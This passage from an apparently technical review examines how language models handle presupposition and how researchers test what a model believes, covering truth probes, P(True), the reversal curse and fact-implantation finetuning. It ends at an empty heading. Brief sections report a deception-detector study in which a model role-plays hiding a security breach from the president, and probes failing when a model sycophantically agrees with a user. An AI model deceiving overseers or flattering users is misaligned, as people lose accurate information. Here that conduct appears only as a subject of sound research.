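| Model | Relevant if-clause | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant | Correlation with people | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.43 | 5.87 | 6.17 | Not significant | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.43 | 6.57 | 6.87 | 0.26 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.07 | 4.70 | 4.30 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.00 | 5.80 | 5.73 | 0.38 | 39% |

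People gave lower ratings when the if-clause was irrelevant, as did the two small models, Llama and Qwen. GPT-5 and Gemini did the opposite. Claude Haiku scored the models' reasoning by marking their written explanations against a checklist based on linguistic theory, and GPT-5 and Gemini scored higher. Two linguists checked a sample and agreed with Claude Haiku's marks 79% of the time. The researchers suggest that the small models resemble people because they have picked up surface patterns, not because they understand presupposition. They also warn that the larger models may just be better at writing explanations, which need not reflect how they reached their answers.

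GPT-5 may have recognised the presuppositions even though its ratings matched people's poorly. It gave a 6 both to "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" and to "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit", and stressed the possessive in its explanation. On the account that motivated the study, hearers should treat the presupposed claim as unconditionally true when the if-clause is irrelevant to it. The instructions were also to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable, so a high rating for Sara's wetsuit is reasonable. The participants seem to have been more influenced by how few people own wetsuits. GPT-5 may have drawn the inference more consistently than they did while giving less weight to plausibility.

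### Evidence from newer models

The early results are a poor guide to current systems. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa have fewer than a billion parameters, and researchers had to train them specifically for the inference task, so some of their errors may come from that training. They also answered immediately, whereas many current models can write out their reasoning before answering.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, measured the effect of thinking by switching it on and off in the same model. Thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 22.2 percentage points on presuppositions from IMPPRES and by 9.9 points on NOPE. None of the 14 models they tested on NOPE became significantly worse. However, thinking did not help with every unstated inference. For example, it made Qwen3-8B 28 points less likely to infer "not all" from "some".

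Newer models also respond to the difference between verbs, which GPT-4 often missed. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a 2026 study of 41 open-weight models, found that both the models and people were more likely to attribute a mistaken belief to a character when the text said that the character "thinks" something. This may be because "thinks" hints that the belief is false, since a writer who agreed with it could have used "knows". The size of the effect in people was near the middle of the range for the models, so it may be possible to learn this hint from text alone.

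Some large models still fail badly on particular constructions. Mikami and Yanaka (2026), in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, tested seven models on Japanese particles such as *mo* ("also"). The Japanese for "Taro might have come too" presupposes that someone else came. GPT-5.2 judged 85% of all the sentence pairs correctly, but only 41.5% of the 1,057 that depended on a presupposition. The other models scored between 26% and 60% on those. One of them sometimes reasoned that "might" cancelled the presupposition as well as the main claim.

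The task itself may explain part of the problem, since a model that takes "follows from" in a strict logical sense has some reason to answer "neutral" when the premise is a question or a guess. Mikami and Yanaka also gave the models one solved example of the same pattern with different words. This raised accuracy across the whole test from 70% to 98% for Swallow, a 70-billion-parameter model with extra training on Japanese, and from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2. The example may have shown the models what counted as a correct inference, or they may just have copied its label. GPT-5.2 was no longer among the strongest models when the study came out, and a result for Japanese particles may not hold for English verbs such as "realise".

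### Telling the main point from the background

A model can answer every inference question correctly without representing one claim as the main point and another as background, because both are labelled "entailment". For example, "Jo's cat went" entails both that the cat went and that Jo has a cat. Comparing results with negated sentences and questions helps separate the two, but a model could pass that test by learning which words support which conclusions.

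Kim and Misra (2026), in *Hey, wait a minute*, tested the distinction through the replies that models consider likely. They used 300 items and ten models, with between 500 million and 8 billion parameters. Half were base models, straight from pretraining, and half were instruction-tuned versions, finetuned to follow requests. For a sentence such as "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous", the method worked as follows:

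1. Split the sentence into "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous".
2. Have the model write ten replies to each.
3. Put the original sentence back together.
4. Compare how probable the model finds each reply after the full sentence.

If the model treats the librarian's fame as the main point, it should usually prefer the replies about fame. But it might also prefer them only because fame comes last, so Kim and Misra ran the same test on "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", where both claims are part of the main point. The preference for the final claim was about 14 percentage points stronger when the other claim was in a clause set off by commas. This difference was about 11 points larger in the instruction-tuned models than in the base models, but model size had no notable effect.

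They then started the replies with either "No, that's not true!" or "Hey, wait a minute", the phrase people use to challenge background content. As expected, "Hey, wait a minute" weakened the models' preference for the main point in the sentences with commas, but not in those with "and". It did not reliably make the models prefer the background claim, though it can do so with people. The effect did not appear with shorter phrases, as in "The librarian, a pasta lover, is famous".

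This is the best evidence here that models track what a sentence is mainly about. Base models do so too, which matters for training because the distinction is available before any training as an assistant. However, the sentences contain appositives, which do not present their content as already known. A model could separate the main clause from an aside without distinguishing "Most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F" from a sentence that gives the temperature as new information.

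### Judging whether the claim is true

These inference tests show almost nothing about whether a model checks presupposed claims against its own knowledge. Jo, Theo and Taro are invented, so there is nothing to check. The model also has to judge only what follows from a sentence. If the premise is "Most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F" and the hypothesis is "Cakes are baked at 450°F", the correct label is "entailment", even for a model that would tell a user to set the oven to 350°F. A model that answered "neutral" because it knew the temperature was wrong would be marked incorrect. To find out whether a model rejects a false presupposition, researchers have to use claims it could know to be false and give it a chance to object.

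## How can one tell what a model treats as settled?

A model can reject a false presupposition only if it has learned something that conflicts with it. Researchers often call what a model has learned its beliefs. Here, a model believes a claim if it consistently uses the claim in its answers and reasoning and defends it. This does not imply that the model is conscious. Suppose a developer has finetuned a model on documents that treat 450°F as the right temperature for baking cakes, and wants to know whether the model now believes this. The table lists five tests the developer could use, from least to most demanding.

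| Test | Example | Why a model might pass without believing the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a blank | "Cakes are baked at ___°F" | It has often seen these words together |
| Compare the claim with a rival | The probability of "450" against that of "350" | It expects this kind of text to contain the error |
| Ask directly | "Is it true that cakes are baked at 450°F?" | It tends to answer "yes" |
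| Presuppose the claim | "Why are cakes baked at 450°F?" | It goes along with the user |
| Set a task that never mentions the claim | "Write a recipe for a sponge cake" | It has memorised one recipe |

### From filling in a blank to using a claim

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced an early test, LAMA, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). LAMA is a collection of facts rewritten as sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". They defined a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing word, and had each model rank about 21,000 candidates. On 305 general questions, the larger version of BERT put the right word among its top ten 57.1% of the time, close to the 63.5% of a system built for answering questions. Some wordings worked better than others, so Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows.

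The scores can also be too high. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models: Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly* (2019) added a negation or a misleading word to the LAMA sentences. Models then completed "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". These completions reflected which words go together rather than what the whole sentence claimed.

Comparing probabilities gives a finer measure than checking which word is most likely. In the earlier example, probabilities of 0.6 for "350" and 0.02 for "450" mean the model favours the correct temperature by 30 to 1. Finetuning might reduce that ratio to 3 to 1, a large change that a fill-in-the-blank test would miss. One can also compare a claim with its negation. However, these probabilities are predictions about text, so a model that has learned the right temperature can still predict the mistakes of a bad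 cookbook.

A direct question asks the model to judge the claim. One version, called P(True), presents a statement, asks whether it is true or false, and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

P(True) = p("true") / (p("true") + p("false")).

Models may lean towards one answer whatever the question. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked three models about the positions of German political parties, phrasing each question once so that the correct answer was "yes" and once so that it was "no". GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time on the "yes" versions but only 63.6% on the "no" versions. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, the figures were 80.1% and 43.1%. A model should therefore count as believing a claim only if it also rejects the claim's negation.

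The same study found that a model can answer direct questions about a fact correctly and still accept a question that presupposes the opposite. For example, the far-right party AfD supports permanent border controls between EU countries. The researchers asked directly whether it did, and also asked a question beginning "Did voters resent the fact that", which presupposed that it did not. They put every question to each model three times. Even where Mistral had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it accepted the false presupposition all three times on a third of the presupposing questions. Where GPT-4o had answered all six correctly, it rejected the false presupposition every time on only 53% of the presupposing questions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that newer models that reason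 before answering still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false presuppositions.

A model's answer to a presupposing question is therefore stronger evidence when it rejects the presupposition than when it accepts it. A model that objects to "Why are cakes baked at 450°F?" very probably has the right temperature available and will use it. A model that accepts the temperature may just be going along with the user.

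The most demanding test leaves the claim out of the prompt. The developer could ask for a sponge recipe, but a better task makes the temperature one step in another problem, such as whether an oven that reaches only 400°F would suit someone who bakes cakes. A model that treats 450°F as the correct temperature for cakes should advise against that oven. The answer must also come from the claim and not from the wording of the task. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of implanted facts, explicitly instructs its grader to make that distinction.

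Changes in behaviour can still be hard to interpret. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports finetuning models to hold various positive or negative beliefs, then testing them on unrelated tasks matched in advance to particular beliefs. Some behaviour changed, but the models' confidence and readiness to give up on hard problems depended only on whether the belief was positive or negative, not on which belief it was. One measure moved in the opposite direction to the prediction. Stating the belief in the prompt also shifted the choices of all ten models, so anyone testing for a trained belief has to keep it out of the prompt.

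### Truth probes

These tests all depend on what a model writes or expects to come next. A truth probe instead uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical procedure:

1. Collect simple statements that are known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France".
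2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at its final token in one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is a list of 4,096 numbers, h.
3. Subtract the average of these lists from each one, so that only the differences between statements remain.
4. Fit a linear classifier, which learns one weight for each number. It estimates the probability that a statement is true as 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)), where w is the list of weights and w·h is the weighted sum. Researchers call w a truth direction.
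5. Test the classifier on statements it has not seen.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To test the finetuned model, the developer would fit a probe on unrelated facts and check whether it classified "Cakes are baked at 450°F" as true.

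A probe can do well on its own test set by detecting something other than truth. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities, the probes for layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on other plain statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones, because they labeled true negated statements false and false ones true. Probes for the middle layers did well on both. Probes also transferred poorly to statements that required counting or several steps of arithmetic.

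One check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies this check to probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. Probes trained on statements comparing numbers classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, compared with 49% for the words-only classifier, so they had clearly picked up more than surface wording. Yet a probe trained only on "larger than" statements was right about "smaller than" statements 7% of the time in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter one.

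Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated the effects of wording, topic and dataset. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 medical exam questions in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang, and tested probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the style lowered the probes' AUROC by about 0.10 on average, and changing the medical specialty lowered it by about 0.03. Moving to two other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21, and differences in question format did not explain the larger drop. The probes seem to have learned something about the original dataset as well as about medicine. They also did no better than asking the model directly whether an answer was correct and using the probability it gave to "yes".

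Other probes have failed more completely. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a classifier derived from models finetuned on wrong answers was almost perfect on the original questions but scored only 0.52 to 0.59 when the questions were reworded. This classifier is not a standard truth probe, so its failure does not directly show that standard probes would fail too.

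When a probe fails on new wording, the cause may be the probe or the model. To tell which, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on the altered statements. If the model still distinguished true from false internally, a new probe should have been able to find the difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored at least 0.96 on simple statements, but their scores fell as typos or unusual word order made the text less like ordinary writing. P(True) fell too. But negation did not lower the scores of the retrained non-linear probes. This suggests that earlier failures on negated sentences came from the probes, while the problem with unusual text lies partly in the model.

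*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama 3.3 70B was trying to tell the truth, a probe trained on any one of definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the others. The same probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, including these cases. A standard truth probe may therefore be least reliable when a model goes along with a user, the same behavior that makes presupposing questions hard to interpret.

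*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that ordinary true-or-false probes, which must classify every statement as one or the other, often assign confident scores to statements that are neither. A confident score therefore does not prove that the model holds any view. A probe also gives a single score for a whole sentence, so its score for "Most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F" could reflect the temperature, the claim about beginners, or both. For this reason, researchers should test the probe on the plain statement "Cakes are baked at 450°F", even if the training documents only presuppose it.

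### What would count as a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether a representation inside a model works like a belief. Meeting each criterion is a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy:** it should usually match the truth on simple, settled questions that the model has had every chance to learn. Otherwise it could not help explain why the model performs well.
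- **Coherence:** it should roughly obey logic and probability, and should not change when someone rephrases the claim. A model that is 90% confident that cakes are baked at 450°F should be about 10% confident that they are not.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it should work for baking, geography and other subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it to decide what to write. If researchers alter the activations so that a true claim registers as false, answers that depend on the claim should get worse.

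The accuracy criterion does not rule out false beliefs. Researchers first find the representation with uncontroversial facts, and can then use it to look for errors such as the 450°F figure.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a system that only predicts the next word cannot believe anything. They say it confuses the goal of a process with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for holding true beliefs, but tracking the truth helped them reproduce. It could also help a model predict text.

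They also warn that accuracy and coherence are not enough, even with a large test set, because other properties coincide with truth on most questions that researchers can use. A probe might detect whether a claim is easy to verify online or whether most Westerners believe it. This is a particular problem for research on presupposition, because a text that takes a claim for granted also implies that people accept it. A probe that detects wide acceptance would respond to such texts even if the model never relied on the claim. Including popular misconceptions among the false test statements would help distinguish truth from wide acceptance.

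The use criterion addresses the problem more directly, but a representation that meets one criterion can fail another. Ying and colleagues found some directions that worked across all the kinds of truth they studied and others that worked for only one. Pushing the activations along the narrow directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction made it slightly worse. The model therefore appeared to use the narrow directions rather than the most uniform one.

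### Playing a role, or believing in one context

A model can also make a false claim as part of a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a test in which the model plays a secret service agent hiding a possible security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. The test would count this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation. When models were told they could stop role-playing, they almost always dropped such characters.

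When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers conclude that some prompts may really change what a model believes, but only within the context where they appear. It is also unclear whether a model finetuned on documents about 450°F believes them or has learned to write like someone who does.

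Truth probes can't reliably show what a model treats as settled, because the activations they read can change with the role the model is playing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B a prewritten conversation in which an AI system makes increasingly strange claims about chakras, supposed energy centres in the body. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, and the probe's classifications on those questions also reversed. Accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. In a scripted debate about AI consciousness, the probe's classifications switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains these results better than changes of belief.

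Smith and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by defining belief through behaviour. They hold that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict what it will do, whether or not anyone can find a matching representation inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the behavioural approach by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and using that to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They found it useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and their predictions generally worked better for more capable models.

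### Separating "settled" from "repeated"

A model that has only learned to repeat a claim should do so most reliably when the prompt resembles its training text. If it treats the claim as settled, the claim should also affect tasks that look nothing like that text. The strongest test is therefore a varied set of such tasks, each in a new conversation that never mentions the claim. The developer in the cake example could ask for advice on buying an oven, an energy estimate for a bakery, and corrections to a recipe that says 350°F. Giving the same tasks to the model before finetuning would show which answers the training changed.

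Some of the tasks should give the model a different role or tell it to drop any role it is playing. Others should challenge its answer, since a model that abandons 450°F at the first objection has not treated it as settled. It also helps to check whether the model presupposes the claim in its own writing, for example by explaining how to stop a crust from burning "at the usual 450°F" when nobody has mentioned a temperature.

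Direct questions in both forms and a probe trained on many subjects are useful checks on these results. Probability ratios are weak evidence of belief, but they can reveal differences too small to change any answer. Experiments comparing presupposing documents with asserting ones should therefore also record the ratios, and use the unprompted tasks to judge whether a difference reflects more than repetition.

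## Does a model learn a fact differently when text refers to it instead of stating it?

To answer this question, researchers could finetune one copy of a model on texts that assert that cakes are baked at 450°F and another on matched texts that presuppose it, then give both copies the same tests. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest studies vary something related, such as word order or whether a text puts the parts of a fact next to each other. They show that wording can greatly affect what a model can do with a fact, though mostly for reasons that apply to assertions as much as to presuppositions.

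### The loss on an asserted and a presupposed claim

Training scores every word the same way, whether it belongs to an assertion or a presupposition. The score is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the word. The table applies this rule to the same claim in two sentences. The probabilities are invented and assume a model that has already learned the correct temperature, 350°F. "450°F" counts as one word.

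| Word | Probability in "Cakes are baked at 450°F" | Loss | Probability in "Most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cakes | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| are | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| baked | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| at | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 450°F | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

The two columns differ only in the last row. That difference depends on the assumption that the model has learned that writers usually put true clauses after "realise", and so assigns a slightly higher probability to the correct temperature there.

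The larger loss hardly changes how strongly training pushes the model towards "450°F". The weight change is calculated starting from the gap between 1 and the probability the model gave the actual word, and for "450°F" that gap is 0.98 in the plain sentence and 0.99 after "realise".

The surrounding text can matter much more. Suppose a cookbook states the baking temperature on its first page and mentions on its fifth that most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F. If both pages are in the model's context, it can copy the number from the first page and might give "450°F" a probability of 0.9, which leaves a gap of only 0.1. A presupposition should therefore teach a model little if the document has already established the claim, but about as much as a plain statement if the claim is new to the document and a human reader would have to accommodate it.

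### The reversal curse

Word order has the best-documented effect. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In one set of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and in another it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model gave exactly the right answer.

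| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that could identify Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time" could not name her when asked who directed it. It gave her name no higher probability than a random name from the same data. The model can reverse a fact like this when it appears in the prompt, but not when it was learned only in training.

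The pattern has held up in later models. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found it in Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored close to zero after finetuning but almost perfectly with the whole dataset in its prompt. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that more pretraining text doesn't remove the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of words and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

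The cause is that training on a sentence that runs from A to B rewards the model for predicting B after A, but never for predicting A after B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this by putting a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the complete sentence, so that the model sometimes had to predict A after seeing B. On the celebrity facts, this raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45.0%. When the researchers blanked out other words but never A, accuracy was 0%. The model's activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart even when it answered both questions, which suggests that it had stored the two separately rather than as one fact it could use in either direction.

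Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They showed that a simplified one-layer model trained only on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" gives every candidate answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" the same score. As a simple partial remedy, they added uninformative statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which let a one-billion-parameter model answer half of the reversed questions.

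This matters for presupposition because writers who take a fact for granted often change the order of its parts, as in "The 450°F heat at which cakes are baked browns the crust". A model trained on many such sentences might do badly when asked what temperature cakes are baked at. A researcher could easily attribute this to presupposition, even though a plain statement in the same order, such as "450°F is the temperature at which cakes are baked", would have had the same result.

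Referring back to a fact can also help by changing the word order. Berglund and colleagues give the example of a text that states that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, then begins its next sentence with "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". This phrase presupposes the fact and puts the description before the name. A text that states a fact and then builds on it can therefore give a model both orders instead of one.

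In the cake example, "What is baked at 450°F?" is not a true reversal of the original claim, because many things besides cakes are baked at that temperature. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns against tests like this, in which swapping the two halves of a sentence produces something that does not follow from it. Facts about cakes are also connected to many other facts. Lampinen and colleagues found that finetuned models did somewhat better than chance on reversals when the training texts contained many related facts, perhaps because those facts gave the models another way to reach the answer.

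### Learning a fact and retrieving it

Even when the order stays the same, small changes in wording can stop a model from retrieving a fact it has learned. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a small model, Pythia-410M, on the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". They then asked for the capitals in other ways. In an earlier round, they had trained one copy of the model only on plain statements and another on different countries in five formats, including questions and commands.

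| Prompt | Correct after plain statements only | Correct after earlier practice with five formats |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Both copies were trained identically on the facts in the test, so the failures in the middle column do not mean that the model had not learned them. Accuracy depended on the last few words before the answer. Across 16 prompts, it rose from 2% when only the final word matched the training sentence to 97% when the final four did. Adding about 30 words of unrelated text at the start of the prompt did not change which prompts worked.

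Adding the factive frame "I know that" hardly reduced the model's recall. This result concerns retrieval, since no fact in the experiment had such a frame in training. Still, it suggests that a presupposition trigger changes little if it leaves the following clause intact, while a presupposing phrase that reshapes the clause can change a lot. The model could barely recall the fact when prompted with "X's capital is", which presupposes that X has a capital, probably because the prompt shares so few of its final words with the training sentence.

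Jang and colleagues also intervened during training by shifting the model's activations, just before each answer, towards those that a different wording would have produced. The training sentences stayed the same. Afterwards the model could complete "The capital of X:" 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% without the shift. A model's internal state while it learns a fact can therefore affect how it can use that fact later. A trigger such as "realise" could have a similar effect if it changed that state enough, but nobody has measured whether it does.

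These figures come from a very small model, and other models were less brittle. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is newer and more than three times the size, answered 60.3% of the list prompts without any help. The wording of a test can still bias an experiment. If one set of documents contains "cakes are baked at 450°F" and another contains "the usual 450°F for cakes", a test that uses only the first wording favours the first set.

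### Stating a fact and referring to it

The closest study to this question is Zhang, Li and Wu's *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024). They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal. For example, Andoria's capital is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. They wrote up these 20 pairs of facts in two ways.

The "narrative" text stated each fact in ten different sentences, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The "referencing" text referred to the same fact through an attribute that applied only within the passage. In one passage, Northbridge is coloured red, Salton blue, Copperton green and Greystone yellow, and the last sentence is "The capital city of Andoria is colored in green". A model that has not learned the capital can only guess among the four colours at the last word, for a loss of about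 ln 4, or 1.4. A model that has learned it can look up Copperton's colour and bring the loss close to zero, so training rewards using the fact rather than reciting it.

Zhang and colleagues finetuned LLaMA 3, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 7B on one text or the other. They first compared probabilities, using two ratios:

comparison ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t′ | r, h)

negation ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t | not r, h)

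The comparison ratio is the probability of the correct answer, "Copperton", after "The capital city of Andoria is", divided by the probability of another city, such as "Northbridge", after the same words. The negation ratio divides that same probability of "Copperton" by its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is *not*". A model that has learned only that certain words go together should have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio near 1, because it will complete both sentences with "Copperton". Training on the narrative text produced this pattern. After training on the referencing text, both ratios were well above 1.

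The researchers then tested whether the models could use the facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Example | LLaMA 3 8B, narrative | LLaMA 3 8B, referencing | Gemma 7B, narrative | Gemma 7B, referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Multiple choice | The same, with four options | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
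| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Indirect reasoning | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Two-step question | Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

Models answered direct questions about equally well after training on either text, but they did much worse after the narrative text when they had to use the answer in a further step. The gap remained in a larger model, LLaMA 3 70B, which scored 35.0% on two-step questions after the narrative text and 91.2% after the referencing text.

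The two kinds of training also changed different parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues restored the finetuned weights to their original values one layer after another, starting from either the input or the output end, and noted when answers failed. Direct answers depended on the middle layers after narrative training and on the lowest third of the layers after referencing training. Multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third in both cases, which suggests that the narrative text had also taught the models a little usable knowledge there.

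The researchers then trained a model on the narrative text, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers, and trained it on the same text again. LLaMA 3 8B's score on two-step questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. The way a text states a fact is therefore only one obstacle. Another is that once a model has found an easy way to predict the words, the loss is too low for it to learn anything more.

Text that refers to facts had a smaller advantage over plain statements when the facts were real. On multi-step questions about recent additions to Wikipedia, LLaMA 3 8B scored 27.4% before finetuning, 61.3% after finetuning on plain statements and 74.6% after finetuning on text that referred to the facts.

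### Is referring to a fact the same as presupposing it?

Zhang and colleagues think referencing text works because it separates the words that make up the fact. Within a passage, Copperton appears with Andoria no more often than three other cities do. But an ordinary presupposition, such as "Most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F", contains the whole claim word for word, so by the same account a model should learn it much as it would from a plain statement.

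The narrative text also contains presuppositions. One of its templates puts the fact in an appositive, "Copperton, the vibrant capital of Andoria", and several others mention a city's animal with the word "its", as in "famous for its lion", which presupposes that the city has one. The referencing passage presupposes only that Andoria has a capital. A reader has to work out from the colours that the capital is Copperton.

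Ordinary prose also contains sentences that rely on a claim without stating it, and they need not use a presupposition trigger. Consider the sentence "Baking paper rated to 425°F will scorch at the normal temperature for cakes." It gives no temperature for cakes, but it is true only if that temperature is above 425°F. A writer who believes cakes bake at 450°F might write many such sentences, and a model that had learned that figure would predict words like "scorch" better than one that had not. If the referencing result extends to natural writing, such sentences may teach a model to reason with the claim better than sentences that state it.

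Indirectness may not have produced the gains. Two of the three referencing templates are multiple-choice quiz questions, one with the options after the question and one with them before it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained on the first will naturally score close to 100% on their multiple-choice test, which makes that score meaningless. The city also comes after the country in one quiz template and before it in the other, and this practice in both directions may have helped with the reverse questions. *From Style to Facts* (2025) found that format has a large effect of its own. When Gemini 1.5 models learned new information by finetuning, question-and-answer pairs generally worked best and Wikipedia-style articles were much less effective. Models also tended to do best when the training format resembled the test.

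Practice in using a fact may matter more. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) trained models on questions that require combining two facts. The models could use a fact as the second step of an answer only if it had served as a second step in training. Passages that refer to a fact instead of stating it give similar practice, because the model must first identify the capital, for example, and then recall something about it. The model gets no such practice from text that only mentions a claim in the background.

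A fair comparison of presupposition and assertion would therefore have to hold much else constant. One could compare "Most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F" with "Most beginners suspect that cakes are baked at 450°F" and with the plain statement. All three put "cakes are baked at" before the temperature, but only "realise" presupposes the claim. If a model trained on the "realise" version held the claim more firmly than models trained on the other two, the trigger would be the likely cause. Some suitable material already exists in the work of Lampinen and colleagues, who attached randomly chosen openings to their invented comparisons, including the factive "Did you know that". They did not compare the openings with each other.

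### What a corpus leaves unsaid

Writers tend to mention what is surprising or useful and leave out what every reader knows, so how often something is mentioned doesn't match how common it is. Researchers call this mismatch reporting bias. Someone writing a recipe that needs an unusually cool oven has to give the temperature and often explains it, while professional bakers may just write "bake as usual" in a note to each other. A model that learned only from explicit statements about temperature could overestimate how often bakers depart from the norm.

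This matters because models learn best what they read most often, and a claim that nobody writes down gets none of the gains that come from being read. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicted whether a model could recall it, in every language tested. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) studied this process by inserting new facts into the training data of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model. Each time the model read a fact, it immediately gave that fact a higher probability, but part of the gain then faded. The gain was largest for the original wording, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for questions that required combining facts.

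Presupposition partly makes up for how rarely people state obvious facts. Hardly anyone writes that ovens are hot, but a phrase such as "the heat of the oven" presupposes it. Much common knowledge probably reaches models this way, since it is too obvious to assert but still comes up when people write about other things. None of these studies measured how much, because they counted mentions of a fact without separating those that assert it from those that assume it.

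### Traces of meaning in what people write next

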